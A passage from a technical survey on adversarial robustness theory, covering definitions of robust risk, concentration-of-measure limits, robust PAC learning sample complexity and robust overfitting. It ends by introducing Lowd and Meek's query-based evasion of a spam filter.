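| 23 kg to 21 kg | heavy, then heavy | heavy, then light | success | success | success |
| 22 kg to 19 kg | heavy, then light | heavy, then light | success | success | failure |
| 19 kg to 21 kg | light, then heavy | light, then light | failure | failure | success |
| 21 kg to 23 kg | heavy, then heavy | light, then heavy | success | failure | failure |

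The sender who goes from 22 kg to 19 kg has made the parcel light, and the classifier correctly labels it light. The sender who goes from 21 kg to 23 kg has moved a misclassified parcel to a weight that the classifier labels correctly. If weights are uniform between 0 and 40 kg, a sender can succeed with 15% of parcels under the prediction-change and original-label definitions, and with 20% under the error-region definition. If the classifier learns the courier's rule exactly, the success rate under the first two definitions stays at 15%, because parcels near 20 kg can still cross the line, but the rate under the error-region definition falls to zero.

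The original-label and error-region definitions agree whenever no change within the budget alters the true label. If the classifier is also right about x, all three definitions agree. In the doctoral thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) considers it fair to assume that the true label stays the same for the photographs in CIFAR-10, where a boat is far from a dog, but less so for handwritten digits, some of which are a short stroke away from an 8.

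Elsewhere the definitions can give very different risks. Gourdeau gives the example of parity, where the label of a string of bits depends on whether the number of ones is odd. Flipping one bit always changes the true label, so a perfect classifier has an original-label risk of 1. A classifier that always answers "even" has a risk of only 1/2 on uniformly random strings. Minimizing original-label risk would therefore lead a learner to prefer the constant classifier to the perfect one.

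Disagreement also arises for monotone conjunctions, functions that output 1 exactly when every bit in some chosen set is 1. If a classifier h checks 20 bits when the true function checks only four, an attacker starting from a uniformly random input has to flip about 10 bits on average to change h's prediction. To reach a string that h gets wrong, she usually only has to set the true function's four bits to 1, which takes about two flips on average. By a bound of Diochnos and colleagues, she never needs more than five. Measuring robustness by prediction changes therefore overstates it about fivefold. A standard algorithm for learning conjunctions can produce such a classifier, because it starts with every bit and drops one only when a positive example rules it out.

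The error-region definition requires the true label of x′ to check whether an attack succeeded, but a data set has labels only for the original inputs. Evaluators therefore normally use the original input's label, which is harmless for small changes to photographs.

### The mass around the error region

Under the error-region definition, the attacker's aim has a simple geometric form. Let E be the error region, the set of inputs where h(x) ≠ c(x). Its probability mass is the ordinary error rate e. An attacker with budget r can reach E from exactly those inputs that lie within distance r of it. If E_r denotes this enlarged set, the robust risk is

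P[x ∈ E_r].

The only properties of the classifier that matter here are the size and shape of E. A defender who cannot bring the error rate below e would like E to have the shape that grows least when enlarged by r. Finding this shape is an isoperimetric problem, like finding the figure with the shortest perimeter for a given area.

The answer is known when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and distance is Euclidean. The best shape is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so every error region satisfies

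P[x ∈ E_r] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. A half-space with mass 1% begins 2.33 from the center, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33. An attacker with r = 2.33 reaches it from half of all inputs, and one with r = 4.65 reaches it from 99%.

The dimension d does not appear in the bound, but a typical input has length about √d. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, an attacker who can change each input by about 8% of its length can thus make it wrong 99% of the time. Random noise of the same length would raise the error rate only from 1% to about 1.02%.

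Every other shape of error region is at least as bad for the defender. If two half-spaces on opposite sides of the center each contain 0.5% of inputs, the attacker with r = 2.33 succeeds on about 80% of inputs rather than the 50% for a single half-space. Lowering the error rate does not help much. At an error rate of one in a million, the attacker needs r = 4.75 to succeed on half of all inputs, only about twice what she needs at 1%.

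Diochnos and colleagues solved the same problem for uniformly random strings of d bits, where r is the number of flipped bits. Flipping about 1.17√d bits raises the risk from 1% to 50%, and flipping about 2.34√d raises it to 99%. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips, while two random strings differ in about 5,000 places. The constant 1.17 is half of 2.33 because the number of ones in a random string has standard deviation √d/2.

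### Concentration of measure

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) that the argument works without an exact solution to the isoperimetric problem. They use the concentration function α(r), the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than r from a set of mass at least one half. A distribution is concentrated if α(r) is tiny even when r is well below the typical distance between inputs.

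They prove that if the error rate e exceeds α(r₁), an attacker with budget r₁ succeeds on more than half of all inputs, and an attacker with budget r₁ + r₂ succeeds on at least 1 − α(r₂) of them.

To prove the first part, suppose an attacker with budget r₁ can reach E from at most half of the inputs, and let S be the set of remaining inputs. S has mass at least one half, so all but a share α(r₁) of inputs lie within r₁ of S. Since E has more mass than α(r₁), some point of E lies within r₁ of a point in S. The attacker can reach E from that point in S, which contradicts the definition of S. For the second part, the inputs within r₁ of E have more than half of the mass by the first part, so all but a share α(r₂) of inputs lie within r₁ + r₂ of E.

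Many standard distributions are concentrated in this sense. In a *normal Lévy family*, with distances scaled so that a typical input has size about d,

α(r) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂·r²/d)

for constants k₁ and k₂. To succeed on a share 1 − γ of inputs, the attacker then needs a budget of at most about

√(d/k₂)·(√ln(k₁/e) + √ln(k₁/γ)).

This grows like √d, while the size of the inputs grows like d. The family includes suitably scaled uniform distributions on spheres and cubes and, if r counts the features changed, every distribution with independent features. With 10,000 independent features of any kind, 304 changes are enough to raise the risk from 1% to 99%.

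The theorem covers every classifier that makes some errors, however it was trained, but not a perfect one, for which E is empty. It concerns only whether a suitable x′ exists. To find x′, the attacker may need full knowledge of h and c and a great deal of computation.

### When two classifiers share a perturbation

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the Gaussian inequality to study transfer. In their data model, each image is g(z), where z is a latent vector drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The generator g is smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance s moves the image by at most ω(s), for some increasing function ω. An attacker with budget r can therefore reproduce any latent move of length up to s = ω⁻¹(r).

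They count prediction changes. For a classifier that assigns no more than half of all images to any one class, an attacker can change the prediction on at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−s²/2)

of images. This is 83% when s = 2, while a latent vector with 100 entries has a typical length of about 10.

Now take two classifiers, h₁ and h₂, that disagree on at most a share δ of images, and suppose that h₁ assigns at most 1/2 − δ of images to any one class. Fawzi and colleagues proved that on at least

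1 − √(π/2)·exp(−s²/2) − 2δ

of images, some single perturbation within the budget changes both predictions. With δ = 1% and s = 2, that is 81%. Sharing the perturbation costs only 2δ.

Low risk allows a small δ, because if each classifier is wrong on at most a fraction δ/2 of images, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least a fraction 1 − δ. The rest of the proof repeats the argument for one classifier with a different target set. For each class i, let A be the set of latent vectors to which neither classifier assigns class i. By the assumption on class sizes, A has mass at least one half, so nearly every latent vector is close to it. If both classifiers assign z to class i, and z′ is a nearby point in A, then adding g(z′) − g(z) to the image g(z) changes both predictions. The argument fails for images on which the classifiers disagree. Each such image is counted twice, once for the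 class that h₁ gives it and once for the class that h₂ gives it, which is why the term is 2δ.

The theorem gives a reason why transfer is possible, but the shared perturbation may depend on both classifiers. An attacker who can see only h₁ may well find a different perturbation, which need not fool h₂. The theorem is therefore compatible with low measured transfer between dissimilar networks.

A changed prediction is not always a mistake. If h₁ and h₂ are both perfect, then δ = 0 and the theorem still gives 83% at s = 2, but both classifiers are right about the new image because the perturbation has changed its true class. The theorem establishes shared errors only if the true label stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that, because human vision is also a classifier, either small changes can fool people too or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many latent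 dimensions.

Under the error-region definition, transfer depends on how much the two classifiers' error regions overlap. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues holds for any undesirable set in place of E, including the set of inputs that both classifiers get wrong. If this set has mass 0.1% under a Gaussian, an attacker with r = 3.09 can reach it from half of all inputs. If the classifiers have no errors in common, no single input can fool both. Low risk therefore makes transfer harder, because it limits the possible overlap.

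### Do images concentrate?

All these results assume a convenient distribution, and natural images may concentrate less. Fawzi and colleagues compared their own bound with measurements on CIFAR-10, using a trained generator with 100 latent dimensions to approximate the distribution of natural images. According to the bound, an attacker can change any classifier's prediction on a quarter of images with a perturbation whose norm is at most 10% of a typical image's. In the measurements, 0.02% was enough against an ordinary network and 0.2% against an adversarially trained one, so the networks were 50 to 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. Part of this gap may come from a pessimistic estimate of how smooth the generator is. The gap shrinks to a factor of about four to six when perturbations are measured by latent distance, which doesn't require that estimate.

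Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the limit from the data, without a generator. They searched for a set that contains at least a given share of the images but has few other images within distance r. Such a set could be the error region of some classifier, so it shows how low the robust risk could be at that error rate. With finitely many images, one can always find an odd-shaped set that looks isolated by chance, so they considered only sets simple enough for the sample to represent both the set and its enlargement, such as everything outside a limited number of boxes. In most settings, the sets they found gave a much lower robust risk than the best robustly trained networks of the time.

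*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) replaced the boxes with half-spaces. The distance from an image to a half-space has an exact formula, the same one that gives a linear classifier's margin, so it is easy to count the images that lie within the attack budget of a half-space. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this change raised the estimated limit that concentration places on an imperfect classifier's robust accuracy from about 82% to above 93%. By that estimate, the robust risk that concentration alone makes unavoidable is below 7%, including ordinary errors.

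This reply is convincing for these image datasets, because a better search could only find sets that grow less, which would raise the permitted accuracy further. But it does not produce a robust classifier, because it shows only that a harmless error region could exist, and training may not be able to confine a network's errors to that region.

Prescott and colleagues also proved an inequality that suggests why images differ from the textbook case. For a Gaussian with correlated coordinates and Euclidean distance, the budget r in the formula is divided by the largest standard deviation in any direction. Suppose 3,072 coordinates have the same total variance as before, but one direction accounts for 20% of it, so the standard deviation in that direction is about 25. If the 1% error region lies at the far end of that direction, the attacker needs a budget of about 58 to reach it from half of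 all inputs, which is more than the typical length of an input. Image data have a few directions like this because neighboring pixels are strongly correlated.

### What the definition does to learnability

A classifier with a tiny error region might still be robust, but *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) showed that learning one in a concentrated space can take an enormous amount of data. One example is Gaussian inputs labeled by an unknown half-space whose boundary passes through the center. For any sample size N, there are two such half-spaces that disagree on a region of mass 1/(100N). With probability at least 0.99, no example falls in that region, so the learner cannot tell which half-space supplied the labels. For at least one of the two, the learned classifier then has an error rate of at least 1/(200N) with probability above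 0.49.

An error rate of 1/(200N) is excellent in ordinary learning, but here the attacker can raise it by moving inputs into the region where the classifier is wrong. To keep the robust risk at or below one half, the learner needs an error rate no higher than Φ(−r). This requires at least 17,000 examples for r = 5 and more than 10²⁰ for r = 10. A distance of 10 is still less than a fifth of the length of a typical input with 3,072 coordinates. Without an attacker, the number of examples needed to learn a half-space grows only in proportion to d.

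Diochnos and colleagues proved the general version for normal Lévy families. A learner who must withstand every budget that grows more slowly than d needs a sample size exponential in d. The result holds for at least half of all half-spaces through the center.

Without an assumption on the distribution, robust learning can be impossible even when the attacker can flip only one bit. Gourdeau illustrates this with two functions that output the first and second bits of a string, respectively. If the two bits are always equal in the data, both functions fit every example, and a learner who picks either one has an ordinary error rate of zero. An attacker who flips one of the two bits makes the functions disagree on every input. Whatever the learner returns, its robust risk is at least 1/2 for one of the two targets, and more data from the same distribution cannot help. The thesis proves that the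 only classes robustly learnable under all distributions are trivial ones, which contain either a single function or two functions that differ on every input.

Gourdeau proved that if an attacker can flip up to r bits of a uniformly random string, then for any κ < 2, a learner needs more than about 2^(κr) examples to learn monotone conjunctions robustly once r is large enough. The proof uses two conjunctions of 2r bits each that share no bits. For r = 10, each outputs 1 on about one string in a million, so in a much smaller sample every label will probably be 0 under both conjunctions, and the learner can't tell which one is correct. Yet on nearly half of all strings, an attacker who flips at most 10 bits can make one conjunction output 1 while the other still outputs 0.

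If the attacker can flip only about log d bits, the standard algorithm for conjunctions is robust with a sample size polynomial in d. When the true conjunction is short, positive examples are common enough for the algorithm to recover it exactly. When it is long, a typical string has too many zeros among the relevant bits for the attacker to set them all to 1, so the learned and true conjunctions both still output 0. A budget of order log d is therefore the most that efficient robust learning can tolerate for this class. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) suggests that requiring correctness throughout a ball may be too strict. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) points out that results still depend on the definition of robustness even when the learner can query points near her examples.

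Under the original-label definition, robust learning typically needs only polynomially more data than ordinary learning, but the learner has to achieve a robust risk close to that of the best classifier in her class, which may be high, as with parity. Under the error-region definition, she has to achieve a robust risk close to zero, because the true function's robust risk is zero.

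## Learning from samples when test inputs will be attacked

Under the original-label definition, an attack changes only the learner's loss function. She still trains on clean examples, but she now wants a low robust risk. In 2026, researchers settled how many examples she needs in the worst case to bring this risk close to the lowest in her class. Up to a constant factor, she needs no more than she would without an attack, provided that she may combine several classifiers from her class into one that lies outside it.

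### Robust PAC learning

A class H is *robustly PAC learnable* with respect to U if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size N(ε, δ) with which some algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a classifier ĥ satisfying

R_U(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of R_U(h) + ε.

This is the agnostic version, and the guarantee must hold for every distribution D. In the realizable version, the learner faces only distributions for which some member of H has zero robust risk, and must achieve R_U(ĥ) ≤ ε. If U(x) contains only x, both versions reduce to ordinary PAC learning.

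Realizability is a stronger assumption here than in ordinary learning, because some classifier in H must be correct on all of U(x), not only at x. If H consists of intervals on the real line and the attacker can move a number by up to r, then practically no examples can lie within r of an endpoint of the true interval. The agnostic version drops this assumption but gives a weaker guarantee. If an attacker can fool every classifier in H on at least 40% of examples, a learner with ε = 0.01 meets the standard by returning a classifier with a robust risk of 41%.

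The obvious algorithm is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which returns the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Adversarial training approximates RERM by using PGD or a similar attack instead of searching U(x) exactly. For a finite class, the classical argument for ERM still works and gives the same sample size, because the robust loss is also always 0 or 1. For an infinite class, the argument depends on the number of patterns of robust errors instead of the number of labelings, and a class with few labelings may have many such patterns.

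### The adversarial VC dimension

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, counted these patterns by defining a *corrupted* classifier for each h. It outputs +1 at x if h outputs +1 throughout U(x), −1 if h outputs −1 throughout U(x), and otherwise a special symbol that counts as wrong whatever the label. The robust risk of h is then the ordinary risk of its corrupted version.

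The *adversarial VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of labeled examples on which the corrupted classifiers produce every possible pattern of right and wrong answers. If this dimension is v, RERM needs at most a constant times (v·log(v/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

Cullina and colleagues proved that half-spaces in d dimensions have adversarial VC dimension d + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension, when the attacker's perturbations are limited to a ball of any of the usual kinds. We scale the weights of each half-space so that the attacker can lower its margin by exactly r. The half-space is then robustly right on example i exactly when its margin mᵢ exceeds r. For n fixed examples, the list of margins depends linearly on the d weights and the constant term, so these lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If n > d + 1, some nonzero vector v is orthogonal to this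 subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to at least zero.

Suppose some half-space were robustly right exactly on the examples where vᵢ is positive. Then no term vᵢ·(mᵢ − r) would be negative and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But by orthogonality the sum equals −r·Σvᵢ, which is at most zero. Therefore no half-space produces this pattern, so no set of d + 2 examples has all patterns.

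The number of examples that this bound requires doesn't depend on r, whereas under the error-region definition a learner of half-spaces on Gaussian inputs needed more than 10²⁰ examples at r = 10. The requirements differ because here the learner only has to match the original-label risk of the best half-space. At r = 10, an attacker can move nearly every input across the true boundary, so the true half-space itself has an original-label risk of almost 1. The best half-space gives practically every input the same label and has a risk of one half, which is easy to match.

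The adversarial VC dimension can also be smaller than the ordinary one. If the attacker can change one feature without limit, they can make any half-space that uses this feature misclassify any example, so the dimension of half-spaces on d features falls from d + 1 to d. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives an extreme case in which H contains all possible classifiers and the attacker can replace any input with any other. The VC dimension is infinite, but only the two constant classifiers can be robustly right, so in the realizable setting the learner needs only one example to choose between them.

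In the other direction, Cullina and colleagues took inputs on a grid of whole numbers and let each classifier output +1 at one grid point and −1 everywhere else. No classifier outputs +1 at two points, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the attacker can change every coordinate by 1. On a two-dimensional grid, consider the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both labeled −1:

| Point with output +1 | Robustly right on (−1, 1)? | Robustly right on (1, −1)? |
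|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | no |
| (0, 1) | no | yes |
| (1, 0) | yes | no |
| (1, 1) | yes | yes |

All four patterns occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. The same construction in d dimensions gives a lower bound of d. The adversarial VC dimension therefore can't provide a useful general bound for RERM in terms of the ordinary VC dimension, but the learner might still succeed in some other way.

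### Why a learner may have to leave her class

A learner is *proper* if it always returns a member of H and *improper* if it may return any function. In ordinary PAC learning, a proper learner can learn every class of finite VC dimension, because ERM is proper. Montasser and colleagues proved that, under attack, some of these classes cannot be learned by any proper learner.

A small version of their construction has three inputs, A, B and C, all labeled +1, whose perturbation sets U(A), U(B) and U(C) do not overlap. H contains three classifiers. Each outputs +1 everywhere except at one weak point, which lies in U(A) for the first classifier, in U(B) for the second and in U(C) for the third. D is uniform over two of the three inputs, and the learner doesn't know which two. The classifier whose weak point lies in the unused input's perturbation set has zero robust risk, so the problem is realizable.

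A learner who sees one example, say A, can rule out the first classifier but has to guess between the other two. A wrong guess lets the attacker fool her classifier on half of all inputs, so her expected robust risk is 1/4. Her ordinary error rate is zero whichever she picks.

The general construction has 3m inputs, and D draws from 2m of them. Each classifier has weak points near m of the 3m inputs. With m examples, every proper learner has robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some such D. No two classifiers share a weak point, so the VC dimension is still 1. Montasser and colleagues then combined these constructions for every m into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner, including RERM, can learn robustly from any number of examples.

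An improper learner can achieve zero robust risk on the small example by outputting the majority vote of the three classifiers. At most one of them outputs −1 at any point, so the vote is +1 everywhere.

Montasser and colleagues showed that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension k and every choice of U. Their bound also involves the *dual VC dimension* k\*, which exchanges the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose outputs take every possible combination of values as the input varies. For intervals on the real line, k\* is 2. Two partly overlapping intervals give all four combinations, since some points lie in both, some in each one alone, and some in neither. Three intervals divide the line into at most seven pieces, which is too few for all eight combinations. In general k\* is less than 2^(k+1), and some classes reach 2^(k+1)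 − 1. For half-spaces k\* is on the order of k.

The 2019 learner runs RERM on small subsets of the sample, each with about k examples. It then uses boosting, which repeatedly shifts weight onto the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, to find a majority vote that is right throughout U(x) for every training input. About k\* classifiers are enough for the vote, so some s training examples determine the final classifier completely, where s is of order k·k\*. The remaining N − s examples act as a test set. A classifier with robust risk ε gets through them without a robust error with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−s), and there are at most N^s ways to choose the s examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is therefore at most

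(s·ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (N − s).

For s = 20, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.9%. But if k = 10, k\* can be as large as 2,047. With s = 20,470, the bound falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 280,000. The number of examples in the 2019 bound can therefore grow exponentially with k.

### The optimal rates of 2026

Two papers removed k\* from the sample size within weeks of each other. In August, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that order

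(k + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough in the realizable setting, for every U. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, followed in September with an independent proof of the same bound and an optimal one for the agnostic setting. Nobody can improve on either by more than a constant factor, because ordinary PAC learning is the special case U(x) = {x} and already requires this many examples.

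Both papers use bagging, a method from the 1990s that runs the same learning algorithm on many random parts of the training sample and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, *binomial bagging*, runs RERM on each of the 2^N subsets of the training sample and gives each input the label that most of the 2^N classifiers output. Equivalently, it gives each input the label that RERM would most probably output if a fair coin flip decided whether to keep each training example.

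We can bound the robust risk of binomial bagging by removing one of N examples, training on the others, and checking whether an attacker can fool the resulting classifier on the removed example. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, in the realizable setting, if each example is removed in turn, the attacker succeeds on at most 60k of the N. The removed example is equivalent to a new test example, so the expected robust risk after training on N − 1 examples is at most 60k/N. For k = 10 and N = 60,000, this bound is 1%.

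The proof is a counting argument over subsets. Let q be the number of examples on which the attack succeeds. For each such example i, fix a point zᵢ in U(xᵢ) where the vote without example i is wrong. Because a classifier without robust errors exists, RERM on any subset containing example i returns a classifier that is correct throughout U(xᵢ). So any classifier that errs at zᵢ must come from a subset that omits example i.

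1. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of their classifiers are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all 2^N classifiers are wrong at zᵢ, and the average classifier is wrong on at least q/4 of the q chosen points.
2. It follows that at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong on q/5 points or more. If a smaller share p were, the average would be at most p·q + (1 − p)·q/5, which is less than q/4 when p < 1/16.
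3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, classifiers in H can produce at most M = (eq/k)^k patterns of errors on q points when q > k. At least 2^N/(16M) subsets must therefore produce the same pattern, with at least q/5 errors.
4. All these subsets omit every example on which the pattern has an error. At most 2^(N − q/5) subsets omit q/5 given examples.

Comparing the last two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/k)^k. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. The inequality fails at q = 60k, where the left side is 4,096^k and the right side is about 16·163^k.

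This argument fails for a single run of RERM, since the attacker can choose a point that fools the one classifier it returns. In the three-input example, each classifier has a weak point in a different place. Montasser's analysis shows that an attacker may be able to fool nearly every RERM classifier somewhere in U(x), yet for most x no single point in U(x) fools a large share of them. The vote protects the learner because the attacker needs one point that fools at least half of the classifiers at once.

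The 60k/N bound holds on average over training samples. To get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about N/4 to N − 1 and take a majority vote over the results.

### What the bounds say about attack success

In the agnostic setting, let R\* be the lowest robust risk in H. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner achieves, with probability at least 1 − δ,

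R_U(ĥ) ≤ R\* + C·( √(R\*·(k + log(1/δ))/N) + (k + log(1/δ))/N ),

where C is a constant that depends on nothing else. The number of examples needed for an excess risk of ε is therefore at most of order (k + log(1/δ))/ε², as in ordinary agnostic learning. Montasser's agnostic bound is weaker by logarithmic factors.

The proof has to change because RERM may now make errors on the examples it keeps. Each example gets the sign +1 if a random subset omits it and −1 if the subset keeps it. The number of errors on omitted examples minus the number on kept ones is then a sum of errors multiplied by random signs, which Rademacher complexity bounds by a term of order √(kN). RERM also makes no more errors on the kept examples than the best classifier in H does.

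This bounds the average share of votes for the wrong label, but the error rate of a simple majority vote could still be twice that average. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore build the vote from the first two thirds of the sample and use the final third to learn what share of the votes must be for +1 before the classifier outputs +1.

The success rate of a perfect attack over all inputs equals the robust risk, so the same bound applies to it. Suppose R\* is 40%, k = 10, δ = 0.05 and N = 130,000. If we set C to 1 for illustration, the excess is about 0.6 percentage points, so a perfect attack succeeds against the learned classifier at most 40.6% of the time.

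The theorem limits how much of the attack success rate comes from learning on a finite sample, but it does not limit R\*. If no classifier in the class is robust at the given budget, attacks will succeed often however much data the learner has. A richer class may have a lower R\*, but it usually has a larger k and needs more examples. The guarantee applies only to learners that vote over exact RERM solutions, so it does not cover an ordinary network after adversarial training.

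### The cost of the vote

Exact binomial bagging is impractical because a sample of 100 examples has about 10³⁰ subsets. The learner can draw random subsets instead, but an attacker may choose any input, so the sampled vote shares must be accurate at every input at once. This is uniform convergence with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged, and it requires on the order of k\* subsets for a fixed accuracy and confidence. The sampled vote can still differ from the exact vote where the exact vote is close. To cover these cases, Hanneke and Shaeiri repeat the counting proof for points where at least a quarter of the relevant votes are wrong, which changes only the constants.

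Their sampled version repeats this for each of the roughly 3N/4 values of t. Montasser's algorithm picks t at random for every run, then draws t examples with replacement from the first t. It needs only about k\* + log(1/δ) runs of RERM, whereas the 2019 algorithm needed about N^k. The runs in both 2026 algorithms are independent, so a learner can do them in parallel.

Montasser also proved that the dependence on k\* is unavoidable for a learner who can access H only through RERM. For every k, there are classes with k\* = 2^(k+1) − 1 for which, after k\* − 1 runs, the robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples the learner has. For k = 10, 2,046 runs can be too few. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, a majority vote over three runs of ERM achieves the optimal rate.

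For the hard classes, after fewer than k\* runs, there are two inputs that each returned classifier labels the same, although the true classifier labels one +1 and the other −1. The attacker presents whichever of the two has the correct label for the current example. The learner does not know which is which, so any function she builds from the returned classifiers is wrong about half the time.

The advantage of voting over a single run of RERM depends partly on the size of U(x). If U(x) contains at most j points, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that one run needs about k·log(j)/ε examples. Montasser's vote removes the log j factor from this bound. For a spammer who can add up to five of 100 words, j is about 79 million, but its natural logarithm is about 18. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, and log j is about 8,700. When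 U(x) is finite, RERM therefore succeeds with enough examples, but the bound may require far more than are available.

Proper learners can also do well for some classes. Hanneke and Shaeiri consider classes where, for some number p and any majority vote over members of H, a single member of H agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/p of the voters dissent. Replacing the vote with that member gives a proper robust learner that needs about p·log p times as many examples. For half-spaces, an analysis using the adversarial VC dimension shows that RERM itself works. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues left open whether any standard class of neural networks requires an improper learner.

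### Extra cost on particular distributions

These bounds cover the worst distribution for each class. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* showed that on an easier distribution, ordinary learning may need far fewer examples than in the worst case, while robust learning does not. In its Gaussian model, the label y is a fair coin flip and the input is y·θ plus independent Gaussian noise in each of d coordinates, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d.

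Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has standard deviation 5. A learner with a single example (x, y) can use w = y·x as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the error rate is below 0.01%. But most of each weight is noise, which makes ‖w‖₁ about 40,700. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of r = 0.25 can lower the margin by r·‖w‖₁, or about 10,200, which is enough to succeed on about half of all inputs.

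If the learner averages y·x over 100 examples, most of the noise in the weights cancels. The average margin is still about 10,000, but ‖w‖₁ falls to about 10,100, so the same attacker can lower the margin by only 2,500. The margin's standard deviation is now about 560, so the attack almost never succeeds.

For noise of order d^(1/4) in dimension d, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. If the attack budget r is not too small, robust accuracy requires between about r²·√d/log d and r²·√d examples, up to constants. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. Its proof uses only the training sample to construct one perturbation for each class. When the sample is too small, adding these perturbations to new examples makes any classifier learned from it wrong on half of them on average. *Robust Alignment* (2026) gives a way to close the gap between the numbers of labeled examples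 needed for ordinary and robust accuracy, using about √d additional unlabeled examples.

This is consistent with the 2026 theorems. Half-spaces in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 10,001, so the worst-case guarantee requires at least on the order of 10,000 examples, with or without an attack. Learning the Gaussian model takes one example without an attack and about 100 with one, both far below the worst case. A defender whose data are easy to classify may therefore need many times more examples for robustness, even though the worst-case rates are the same with and without an attack.

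The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* has a second model in which every input coordinate is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with r < 1, and one example is then enough. A thresholding layer, which applies the same idea, greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

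### Robust overfitting

In the same paper, an adversarially trained network classified almost all CIFAR-10 training images correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy on attacked training images was therefore a very poor guide to how often attacks would succeed on new images.

Longer adversarial training can raise a classifier's error on attacked test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked this error under PGD attack as training continued. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving or levels off. Here, the error on attacked training images kept falling while the error on attacked test images rose, a pattern the paper calls *robust overfitting*. The table shows the results for ℓ∞ attacks, with errors counted over all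 test images.

| Data set | Budget r | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training still matched TRADES, a newer method that had reported a 43.4% error on CIFAR-10. Changing the size of the network did not prevent robust overfitting, and no regularization or data augmentation method on its own did significantly better than early stopping. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), robust overfitting remains a central failure of adversarial training, and early stopping and weight averaging only partly reduce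 it.

These results resemble the failure of RERM, since further training fits the attacked sample better but yields a classifier that is easier to attack. They may be the same failure in practice, but the theorem does not establish this, because it concerns a specially constructed class and gradient training finds only an approximate RERM solution. A perfect fit is also not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data and still have a small robust test error if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the budget.

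Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote over adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting. Each network would need its own training run on about half the data, and having less data would probably make each one easier to attack on its own. The vote would help only if the networks erred at sufficiently different points in U(x).

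## Counting queries: the attacker as learner and the attack as lesson

An attacker who sees only a classifier's predictions has a learning problem. Her examples are the inputs she submits, labeled by the classifier. She wants to evade the classifier, which may take far fewer examples than copying it. The defender can learn too, because every successful attack reveals an input that the classifier gets wrong.

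### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, posed the attacker's problem with a spammer in mind. She has an ideal message xᵃ, the one that sells best, but the filter blocks it. Sending a different message x costs her

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ·|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ > 0 is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, might cost more than removing most other words. The *minimal adversarial cost* is the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through. If every aᵢ is 1 and each feature records whether a word is present, the cost is the number of changed words.

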